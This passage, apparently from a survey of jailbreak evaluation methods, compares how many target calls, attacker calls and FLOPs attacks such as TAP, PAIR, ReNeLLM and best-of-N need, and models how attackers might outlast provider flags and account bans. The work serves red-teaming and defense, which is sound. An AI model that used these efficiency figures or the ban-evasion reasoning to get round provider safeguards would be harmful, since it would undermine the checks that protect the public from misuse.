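He et al. ran 11 published attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls to the target model per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests at 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N sampling, but at 100 calls it was behind, at 91.5% to 96.0%. With 200 requests in the test, TAP was ahead by 34 requests at 5 calls and behind by nine at 100. The researchers warn against relying on small differences at a single budget. However, the same crossover appears in the average over all five models on a different set of 100 requests. There, TAP led 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, the two attacks tied at 59.6% at 30, and TAP trailed 71.6% to 78.6% at 100. A paper that tested only one budget could therefore have presented either attack as the stronger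 one, depending on the budget.

A likely explanation is that a language model's first rewording is a better guess than a random change, but its later rewordings resemble its earlier ones. Chao and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in PAIR, whose attacker model got stuck in a loop when conversations ran past 50 rounds.

Best-of-N may need many more calls to catch up with TAP on better-defended models. With 20 calls and a different judge, best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 50% for TAP. The rates were 2% and 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 12% and 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. He et al. did not run these models to 100 calls, so it is unclear whether best-of-N would have caught up.

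In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), sampling attacks did better on GPT-5.1 than attacks that learn from the target's responses, but this result reflects one unusually effective attack more than the value of feedback. The study ran 30 attacks on ten models, with each attack at its own default settings rather than an equal budget. On GPT-4, attacks that use feedback averaged 71.5% and sampling attacks 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the averages were 26.8% and 50.9%. However, the sampling group has only five members, and two of them are variants of a single attack that reached 94% and 90%. By subtraction, the other three averaged about 23.5%.

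### Target calls against attacker calls

An attacker can often make fewer target calls by doing more work beforehand. ReNeLLM, the attack with the fewest target calls in He and colleagues' comparison, has a model rewrite the request and a filter check the result. If the result fails, the model rewrites it again, up to ten times, before ReNeLLM sends anything to the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM passed a 60% success rate with a budget of one target call, but it averaged 17.46 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach 60% and averaged 7.14 attacker calls.

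Neither attack is cheaper in both resources, so the choice depends on their relative prices. PAIR makes one attacker call per target call and stops when it succeeds, so it also averaged about 7.14 target calls. If a target call costs t and an attacker call costs a, the cost per request is:

ReNeLLM: t + 17.46a

PAIR: 7.14t + 7.14a

The two sums are equal when t is about 1.7 times a. The attacker model in this test was a small open-weight model that people can run themselves, so a call to a monitored commercial service could easily cost more than 1.7 times as much, which would favor ReNeLLM. The sums leave out calls to ReNeLLM's filter and to the judges, which He and colleagues did not count.

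No attack driven by a language model needed both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls at every success threshold tested. At 90% success on the same model, ReNeLLM needed a budget of 4 target calls and averaged 30.34 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 and averaged 19.97. But the trade-off can be very small. With a different attacker model, a larger target and different requests, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 7 target calls to reach the same threshold and averaged 3.79 attacker calls, a negligible saving of 0.04 attacker calls.

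The trade-off also reflects the design of these particular attacks. ReCode, which He and colleagues built later, drops the filter and makes exactly one attacker call per target call. With a budget of 20 target calls on five models, ReCode succeeded on 81.0% of requests with an average of 7.00 attacker calls, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 57.0% with 18.69. Adding the filter back to ReCode raised its average to 19.01 attacker calls and slightly lowered its success rate. An evaluator who had treated the earlier trade-off as a fixed property of the models would have overestimated how many attacker calls an attack needs.

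### Target calls per success

A success rate and an average number of calls can point in different directions. When Mehrotra and colleagues attacked Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 target calls per request and PAIR only 55.0, but TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%. Dividing the average by the success rate combines the two. With n requests, an attacker makes n × (average calls) calls in total and obtains n × ASR successes, so n cancels:

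target calls per success = average target calls ÷ ASR

This gives about 194 calls per success for TAP and 229 for PAIR, even though TAP uses more than twice as many calls per request.

The table applies the formula to He and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. They don't report the average number of calls for attacks with fixed templates, but it can't exceed the number of templates.

| Attack | Source of prompts | ASR | Average target calls | Target calls per success |
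|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Attacker model | 98.5% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 96.0% | at most 5 | at most 5.2 |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 89.0% | at most 8 | at most 9.0 |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 34.0% | at most 8 | at most 23.5 |
| TAP | Attacker model | 85.0% | 27.5 | 32.4 |
| PAIR | Attacker model | 78.5% | 29.2 | 37.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 72.5% | 44.0 | 60.7 |
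| Rainbow Teaming | Attacker model | 63.0% | 63.0 | 100.0 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 54.5% | 64.2 | 117.8 |
| AutoDAN | Attacker model | 29.5% | 82.6 | 280.0 |
| GPTFuzzer | Attacker model | 15.0% | 88.1 | 587.3 |

All three sets of templates needed fewer target calls per success than TAP or PAIR, but a count of calls does not include the work of writing the templates. A lenient judge could also have inflated the results, although a stricter one lowered CodeAttack's success rate only slightly on two other models, from 89% to 86% and from 82% to 76%.

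A figure such as 32 calls per success does not mean that 32 calls will get an answer to whatever the attacker wants to know. Let m be the average number of calls on the requests that succeed. Failed requests use B calls each, so:

target calls per success = m + B × (1 − ASR) ÷ ASR

Best-of-N on GPT-4o used about 34 calls per success on requests that succeeded (m) and about 83 on requests that never did. For TAP, the corresponding figures are about 15 and 18. An attacker who needs one particular answer can't substitute an easier one. Best-of-N failed on 91 of the 200 requests after 100 calls each, so their costs are censored at 100 calls.

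The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. If those 91 requests would never succeed with best-of-N, raising the limit from 100 calls to 1,000 would produce the same answers but increase the calls per success from 118 to about 870. A sensible attacker would give up earlier or switch to another attack. Evaluators who report calls per success should therefore also report the cutoff and the success rate, and preferably the whole curve.

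*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to measure a defense, a model trained to look for signs of manipulation across a conversation before each reply. The ratio is the attacker's effort per success with the defense divided by the effort per success without it. It ranged from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks that spread a request over several messages. The unit of effort differs between attacks and may be a message, an attempt or a search step, so the ratios can't be converted directly into numbers of calls to the attacked model.

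The largest multiplier is the least certain. It comes from an attack that succeeded on 104 of 120 requests (86.7%) without the defense and 2 of 120 (1.7%) with it. That drop multiplies the number of queries per success by 52, and longer searches account for the remaining factor of 2.3. One more success against the defense would have lowered the multiplier to about 81, one fewer would have raised it to about 244, and with no successes it would have been undefined. The defense clearly helped a great deal against this attack, but two successes are far too few to tell whether it multiplied the queries per success by 80 or by 240.

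### Subtracting a penalty for extra calls

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose building the cost into the success rate itself. Their metric, ASR-STEP, gives a failed attack a score of 0. A successful one gets

score = 1 − c × (K ÷ N)²

where K is the number of target calls after the first, N is the largest number of extra calls allowed, and c is the weight of the penalty. They set c to 0.2, so a success scores between 0.8 and 1. ASR-STEP is the average score over all requests and must lie between 0.8 × ASR and ASR.

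On the three models tested, PAIR's success rates were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its ASR-STEP scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48.0%. Each score is exactly 0.8 times the success rate, which is the lowest value the metric allows, so the scores add no information beyond the success rates.

This is because every success received the full penalty. Menon and Cheng say that PAIR used all 20 of its iterations, although their definition has an attack stop at its first success. For both to be true, every success would have had to come on the last permitted call. That is very unlikely, because Chao and colleagues found that PAIR's successes come most often in the first or second round of a conversation. The scores probably reflect how the program ran or recorded the searches, not how many calls PAIR needed.

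Even with correct counts, the result would depend on two arbitrary choices, the penalty weight c and the limit N. On the model Zephyr, PAIR scores 48.0% and GCG 45.1% when c is 0.2, but if c were 0.4, GCG would lead with 37.1% to PAIR's 36.0%. The method gives no basis for choosing the weight. N matters because the penalty depends on the fraction of the allowed calls an attack uses. The same success after 20 extra calls scores 0.8 if the limit is 20 and 0.95 if it is 40. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting ASR-STEP next to the ordinary success rate, but reporting the average number of calls there would be more useful, since readers could then apply whatever penalty suits their situation.

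### Limits, flags and bans

Menon and Cheng's reason for counting calls is sound, since every call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) had already made this point about classifiers, where each query carries a cost or a risk of detection. Language model providers limit how fast customers can send prompts and may warn, restrict or suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones.

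A rate limit matters only for long searches. If a provider allowed 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who needed 256,000 would take more than eight months, while one who needed 118 would finish on the first day.

Bans can matter at much lower counts, and a simple model shows how. Suppose the provider flags each of the attacker's calls with probability q and bans an account at its k-th flag. If the attacker needs C calls per success, then on average:

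calls per account = k ÷ q

accounts per success = C × q ÷ k

With q = 5% and k = 3, an account lasts about 60 calls. Based on the GPT-4o figures, best-of-N would need about two accounts per success, while TAP would get about two successes per account and ReNeLLM about 15.

This model assumes that flags are independent and equally likely on every call, that bans take effect immediately, and that the attacker can continue the search from a new account that the provider cannot link to the old one. If the provider can link accounts, the attacker needs more of them. An attacker who learns which prompts raise flags and avoids them can make more queries with the same number of accounts.

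The number of flagged queries can matter more than the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a flagged query should count for more than an unflagged one because it can trigger throttling or suspension. They designed attacks on classifiers that reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some of these attacks required far more queries overall.

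He and colleagues tested the ReCode attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which allows a similar comparison for a language model. The full attack made 1,580 calls to obtain 46 successes, and a content filter blocked 40.4% of the calls. A version without one of its components made 1,198 calls for 57 successes, and the filter blocked 15.1%. The full attack therefore averaged 34 calls and 14 blocks per success, while the simpler version averaged 21 calls and 3 blocks. If a provider treated each block as a flag and banned accounts at the third, the full attack would need about 4.6 accounts per success and the simpler one about 1.1. Removing the component cut calls per success by 39%, and under this ban rule it would have cut accounts per success by 77%.

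A provider can't set the threshold very low, because it will also flag some honest customers. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless calls, a customer who makes 10,000 calls a year would get one flag on average and have about an 8% chance of getting three or more. Banning 8% of these customers every year would be unacceptable for most businesses, so a provider would probably let old flags expire. But an attacker who can tell which calls raised flags could then stop after two flags each month. At q = 5%, this allows about 40 calls a month from one account, so best-of-N would take about three months per success, while TAP would take less than one month.

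In this case, the attacker loses time to the ban instead of accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures evasion in time, using a curve that relates the time an attacker spends getting around safeguards to the number of requests they get answered.

An attacker with several accounts could shorten the wait by using them in parallel. For this reason, *Blacklight* (2020), which describes a defense for image classifiers, favors rejecting every detected query over banning accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) is more favorable to bans, because each new account may require another payment or verification method and switching between accounts can itself look suspicious. The cost a ban adds therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open an account that the provider can't connect to the banned one.

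## Estimating success under repeated sampling

He and colleagues allowed each attack at most 100 calls per request, but a patient attacker could make 10,000. Testing every model with that many calls is expensive, so evaluators try to predict ASR@N at large N from a smaller test. This requires knowing how the success rate grows with N, and most of the evidence on that comes from best-of-N jailbreaking.

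### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack, which repeats a request with random changes to its characters each time. The researchers made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They used GPT-4o to judge the responses, then read every response it flagged themselves to exclude false successes.

The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain words worked on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none to Gemini. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes took no more than 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

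Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ASR is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests still unsolved. At an ASR of 95%, for example, it is 5.1%. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by the same factor, 10^b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fitted the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and got a = 3.436 and b = 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). With these values, the formula gives an ASR of 44% at 100 attempts and 82% at 10,000, slightly above the measured 41% and 78%.

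These were leading models in 2024. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the attack succeeded on 89% or 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts, depending on the judge. Tests by He and colleagues on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped at 20 calls per request. The nearest evidence for more recent Claude models comes from a different attack, which disguises requests in fixed ways. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that about 50,000 such attempts on each model produced 80 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Claude Fable 5 (0.04%).

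A low success rate per attempt does not guarantee a low ASR@N. If every request had a 0.17% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts per request would succeed on 82% of requests. If 1% of requests had a 17% chance and the rest had none, the average rate per attempt would be the same, but ASR@N could never exceed 1%. A prediction of ASR@N must therefore account for how p, the single-attempt success probability, varies between requests.

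### Why the failure rate falls so slowly

If attempts on one request are independent, the chance that all N fail is

(1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. This chance falls exponentially, because every additional 100 attempts multiplies it by 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this pattern for individual requests in the best-of-N data, which raised the question of why the average failure rate over requests falls much more slowly.

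The simplest case to work out is one where p is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally common among the requests. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

If the per-attempt success probability p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across requests, 10% of requests remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999, so a tenfold reduction in failures takes about ten times as many attempts. If every request instead had p = 50%, the average of the uniform distribution, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

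The average failure rate falls slowly because the easy requests are solved first. After N attempts, the unsolved requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N, which make up 1/N of all requests in the uniform case. If the density of p is instead proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^b, a power law with exponent b. The uniform case has b = 1. When b is less than 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are common and the failure rate falls more slowly.

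Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the connection holds in both directions under mild conditions. If the density near zero is C × p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large N is close to C × Γ(b) × N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Conversely, if the average failure rate follows an exact power law at large N, the density near zero has this form.

The Beta distribution is a flexible way to describe how p varies. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are positive constants. The average failure rate after N attempts is a product of N fractions:

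β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails when all earlier ones have failed. The fractions rise toward 1 because every failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. With α = β = 1, the distribution is uniform and the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × N/(N + 1), which again equals 1/(N + 1). For large N, the product is close to

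[Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

so α is the exponent b of the power law.

For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 9.1%. About 26% of requests remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 11% after 1,000. If every request had p = 9.1%, fewer than 0.01% would remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Each tenfold reduction in failures takes about 316 times as many attempts (10^(1/0.4)).

One of the models, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law, and its failure rate fell faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request to this model within the 10,000 attempts, so the data contained no group of requests with p close to zero to slow the fall in the average failure rate. This result is less certain for the model in general than for the 159 requests tested, because the 95% upper limit on the share of requests in a larger pool that would survive 10,000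 attempts is still about 2%.

### The average cost can be infinite

For a single request, the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p. An evaluator who wants one cost figure for a model might average this over all requests. If the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the average contains the integral

∫ (1/p) × p^(b−1) dp = ∫ p^(b−2) dp, starting from p = 0

This integral is infinite whenever b is at most 1, because a few extremely hard requests add more to the average number of attempts than all the easy ones together. In the uniform case, the average equals the sum of the failure rates after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and grows without limit.

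Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.256 and 0.492 for six commercial models. The fitted curve reaches a given ASR at (a ÷ −log(ASR))^(1/b) attempts, which gives the last two columns of the table.

| Model | b | Attempts for 50% ASR | Attempts for 90% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.448 | 20 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 29 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 67 | 7,800 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 170 | 71,000 |
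| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 1,400 | 680,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 5,500 | 8.7 million |

The figures above 10,000 are extrapolated from the data, so they are only as reliable as the fitted law. Within the data, the number of attempts needed depends heavily on the request. On GPT-4o, a request at the 90th percentile of difficulty takes over 100 times as many attempts as the median request.

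The average number of attempts per request is always finite in a real test, because the test has a limited number of requests and a cap on attempts. The average depends on that cap, as does the number of calls per success. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an attacker who gives up after 100 attempts makes an average of 67 attempts per request. This rises to about 420 with a cap of 1,000, about 2,400 with a cap of 10,000 and about 12,700 with a cap of 100,000.

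The median does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how many attempts the hardest requests would have taken. It is about 170 attempts for any cap above 170. Evaluators should therefore report the median and other quantiles, such as the number of attempts needed to succeed on 25% and 75% of requests. If the ASR at the cap is 78%, they can compute every quantile up to the 78th percentile and report the remaining 22% of requests as censored at the cap.

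These quantiles have to cover all requests, including the failures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran best-of-N on three open-weight models and report a median of 11 to 25 queries to the first success, counting only requests that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. On Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 100 requests had no success in those attempts, so the median over all 100 requests must be higher.

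None of these figures shows how many attempts a particular harmful request will take, because that depends on the request's own p, which could be 10% or 0.001%. The benchmark provides only a starting estimate, which the attacker should lower after each failure. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a request that has failed 10,000 times has about an 18% chance of succeeding in the next 10,000 attempts.

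Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts they took and found rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models. A request that is hard on one model is therefore likely to be hard on another, but the numbers of attempts agreed much less well. An evaluator concerned about a specific request, such as one for a particular weapon, has to test that request directly. If M attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/M, so 10,000 failures imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least 3,300 attempts per success.

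### Estimating ASR@N from stored attempts

An evaluator who has stored M attempts on each request can estimate ASR@N for any N up to M without sending more queries. Suppose k of the M attempts on a request succeeded. If the evaluator picks N of them at random, the chance that all N are failures is the number of ways to choose N from the M − k failures, divided by the number of ways to choose N from all M. Writing C(M, N) for the number of ways to choose N items from M:

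ASR@N = the average over requests of [1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)]

If there are fewer than N failures, any choice must include a success and the bracket equals 1. For a request with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 10 is

1 − (90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99) = 19.1%

The shortcut of estimating p as k/M = 2% and calculating 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3% gives estimates that are too low on average, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, whereas the exact formula is unbiased.

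The exact formula requires the evaluator to keep sampling after the first success, because otherwise k can't be larger than 1. Hughes and colleagues stopped each search at a success and sent the attempts in batches of 60. These data show when an attack first succeeded on each request but allow only a rough estimate of p. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed them as if every request had received a fixed number of independent attempts. They suspect this is why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems.

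The formula also assumes that the stored draws are different attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs were not. One of their attacks re-encodes each request in a fixed way, so it sends the same prompt every time, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The 100 responses to each request were therefore one attempt repeated 100 times, apart from small numerical variations in the hardware. Applying the formula to such data reveals almost nothing about what an attacker could achieve with 100 different attempts. Zhang and colleagues then raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests.

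They suggest counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In their corrected tests, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main comparisons. A low ratio is worth investigating but does not always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks a prompt returns the same refusal every time.

Randomly changing the prompt can make up for a lack of randomness in the model's sampling. When Hughes and colleagues reran their attack at temperature 0, the final ASR fell by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Resending the plain request 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the ASR. Even at temperature 1, random changes to the prompt multiplied the ASR after 500 attempts by 3.5 to 22 on three leading models.

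Repeating one prompt is also less effective than trying new ones when some prompts never work. Suppose half of the possible variations of a request have a 20% chance of success and the other half have none. If the attacker tries ten variations chosen at random, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the attacker picks one variation at random and sends it ten times, that chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^10, or 55%. Variations differ in practice too. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had worked once again, the prompts succeeded 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

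A defense can add its own randomness. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, which has the target model judge a request before answering it, within the same response. The model samples this verdict like any other text, so an attacker who resends the same prompt gets a new verdict each time. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate filter stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, the attacker had succeeded about 20 times against SAGE, across 12 requests, and about 440 times against the filter, across only 10. Resending a blocked prompt is pointless against a separate filter that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend this design, though they did not measure its extra running cost or how often it would block harmless requests.

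### Predicting beyond the attempts made

The exact formula can't predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The simple shortcut, 1 − (1 − k/M)^N, gives an estimate, but it can be badly wrong. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The shortcut would then put the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at zero, when it is actually 99.3%.

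Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating the distribution of p instead of each request's p separately. They make n attempts at each request and count the successes, then find the α and β that make the full set of counts most likely. This is called a Beta-binomial fit, because p follows a Beta distribution and the number of successes for a given p follows a binomial one. A request with no successes is not treated as impossible, because the fit infers from the other requests how small its p might be. Finally, they start from the measured ASR@n and extend it along the power law:

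predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

If the ASR is 70% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or 88%.

The Beta-binomial method was tested with three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to predict ASR@1000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. For best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while the shortcut predicted 77.2% and the Beta-binomial method predicted 89.4%. Its largest error, 6 points, came from the same attack and model with the other judge. The method still worked fairly well with fewer requests, with an average error of 2.1 points for 80 requests and 2.9 for 40.

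*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used a Beta-binomial fit to predict how often models solve problems when they have many attempts. Its version allows the number of attempts to differ between problems, so researchers can take more samples where they are most informative.

Predicting the success rate is easier than predicting the cost. Solving the formula for N gives the attempts needed to reach a target ASR:

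N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) ÷ (1 − target)]^(1/α)

In the same example, the ASR is 70% after 100 attempts and the target is 95%. The attacker needs about 39,000 attempts if α is 0.3, 8,800 if it is 0.4, and 3,600 if it is 0.5. Over the same range of α, the predicted ASR@1000 varies only from 85% to 91%. An error in α that hardly changes the predicted success rate can therefore change the estimated number of attempts by a factor of ten. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means the attacker can reach a high success rate with few attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.

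Their own tests of this second formula were not demanding, because none of the predictions went much beyond the 200 attempts per request they had already made. They predicted that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95%, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

The Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed with enough attempts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be true of best-of-N, but say it needs to be confirmed at much larger N. If a filter blocks every variation of some requests, p is zero for those requests and the ASR levels off below 100%. A test with 100 attempts per request can't distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a million.

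### Doubts about the power law

Two later studies question whether a power law holds at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks follow a different one:

failure rate ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The first part is the usual power law with exponent ν. The exponential factor appears when an attack has at least some minimum chance of success on every request. For example, if p is uniform between 1% and 100% instead of between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate is 0.99^N ÷ (N + 1). This is about 10% lower than in the 0 to 100% case after 10 attempts, and more than 20,000 times lower after 1,000.

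Halder and colleagues compared plain requests with requests to which an automated attack had added text. On small open-weight models, the failure rate for plain requests fell slowly with repeated attempts, roughly as a power law, while the attacks could make it fall much faster. On a stronger commercial model, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. If they are right, a forecast based on a power law could greatly underestimate the success of a strong attack on a weakly defended model. The average number of attempts needed would also be finite, because no request would need more than 1/p attempts on average, where p is the lowest per-attempt success probability of any request.

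Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a simpler explanation for the exponential part. Every benchmark has a finite number of requests, one of which is the hardest. Once the attack has almost certainly succeeded on all the others, the average failure rate is the hardest request's failure rate divided by the number of requests, and it falls exponentially because the failure rate for any single request does. The crossover would then be a property of the benchmark, not of the model or the attack. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets from a set of 400 harmful requests. As expected, the exponential fall began later for larger subsets.

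This explanation could also account for the behaviour of Llama 3 8B, where the attack succeeded on all 159 requests, but it does not rule out Halder and colleagues' account. Biroli used random changes to the input, while Halder and colleagues report the crossover for stronger attacks. A strong attack makes the hardest request easier, so the crossover would happen at a lower N under either explanation. Researchers could distinguish the two by repeating the strong attacks on a much larger set of requests. If the crossover moves to a higher N, the benchmark's size is probably responsible. If it stays at the same N, the minimum chance of success is probably real.

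Biroli also disputes the power law itself, under which the exponent should settle at a constant value. In Biroli's data on small open-weight models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. An early rise is weak evidence against the power law, because the exponent of a Beta curve also starts low before settling at α. But the exponent in Biroli's data showed no sign of levelling off, which is evidence against a fixed value.

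Biroli instead proposes that p is approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Like the Beta distribution, this lets difficulty vary widely between requests, but it makes extremely hard ones much rarer. The failure rate therefore falls faster and faster as N grows.

Biroli fitted this model to results from 100 variations of each request and predicted the failure rate after 10,000 variations. On two models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. The advantage remained with a stricter judge. However, Biroli sampled each of the 100 variations 300 times, for a total of 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the test of 10,000 attempts used. The result supports the shape of the curve but does not show that an evaluator could save queries this way.

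On the smaller of the two models, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They differed only where the failure rate was below 0.1%, or less than half a request on a benchmark of 400 requests.

The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli mostly added random noise to their internal representation of the text, at a strength chosen to give a median success rate of 1% to 5% per attempt. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but the earlier studies show hints of the same drift. Hughes and colleagues predicted ASR@10,000 from 1,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 points for text, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve forecasts of ASR@1000 were also too low, and two were too high. An exponent that rises with N would produce errors in this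 direction.

The choice of distribution also determines whether the average number of attempts per success is infinite. Under the log-normal model, the average of 1/p is finite but exceeds the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the logarithm of p. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fit gives a σ of 1.76. The fit implies about 81 attempts per success for the median request and an average of about 380 over all requests. A Beta distribution with α of at most 1 would give an infinite average for the same model. The two distributions differ mainly in the number of extremely hard requests, which only a much longer test could measure. Either average therefore depends more on the chosen formula than on the data.

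## Adding up the computation an attack uses

Counting attempts doesn't measure how much computation each one uses. One attempt may need a single response from the target, while another may need more than a hundred passes through it or a call to a second model. Some researchers therefore add up an attack's computation in FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues do this in *Risk Under Pressure*, using much the same rule that Boreiko and colleagues applied in their study of the perplexity limit.

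### From tokens to operations

To process one token, a model uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters that processes L tokens therefore needs

forward pass ≈ 2 × N × L FLOPs

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion FLOPs per token, so a 250-token response takes 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. Attacks that use gradients also run the calculation backward to measure how each input token affects the output. Both studies count this backward pass as twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

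The rule also helps readers check published totals. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports an average of 0.53 TFLOPs per success for an attack on a model with 70 billion parameters. A model of that size uses 0.14 TFLOPs per token, so the reported total covers fewer than four tokens, although it should cover every response the attack generated. A total a thousand times larger would cover about 3,800 tokens, which is more plausible. As it stands, readers can't compare the reported total with those from other studies.

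### One step of three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues divide each attack into steps. In every step, the attack produces a prompt, the target responds and a judge checks the response. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters. The template attack, JailBroken, picks a ready-made template at random. PAIR uses an attacker model with 7 billion parameters. GCG computes a gradient, tests 128 small changes to the prompt on the target and keeps the best one. The costs are:

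template step = 2 × N(target) × L(response) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge input)

PAIR step = template step + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker)

GCG step = template step + (128 + 3) × 2 × N(target) × L(prompt)

The 3 in the last line is the compute for the backward pass, which is twice that of a forward pass, plus 50% for other work. The 128 candidates take so much more compute that changing the 3 to 2 or 4 changes the total by only about 1% on larger models.

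The table shows this calculation for an 8-billion-parameter target. It uses the midpoint of each length range in the paper: 250 tokens for the response, 100 for the GCG prompt and 2,000 for the judge's input. The paper gives no length for PAIR's attacker model, so the 500 tokens here are an assumption.

| Cost in TFLOPs | Template | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
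| Attacker model | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Testing 128 candidates | 0 | 0 | 204.8 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 36 | 43 | 245.6 |

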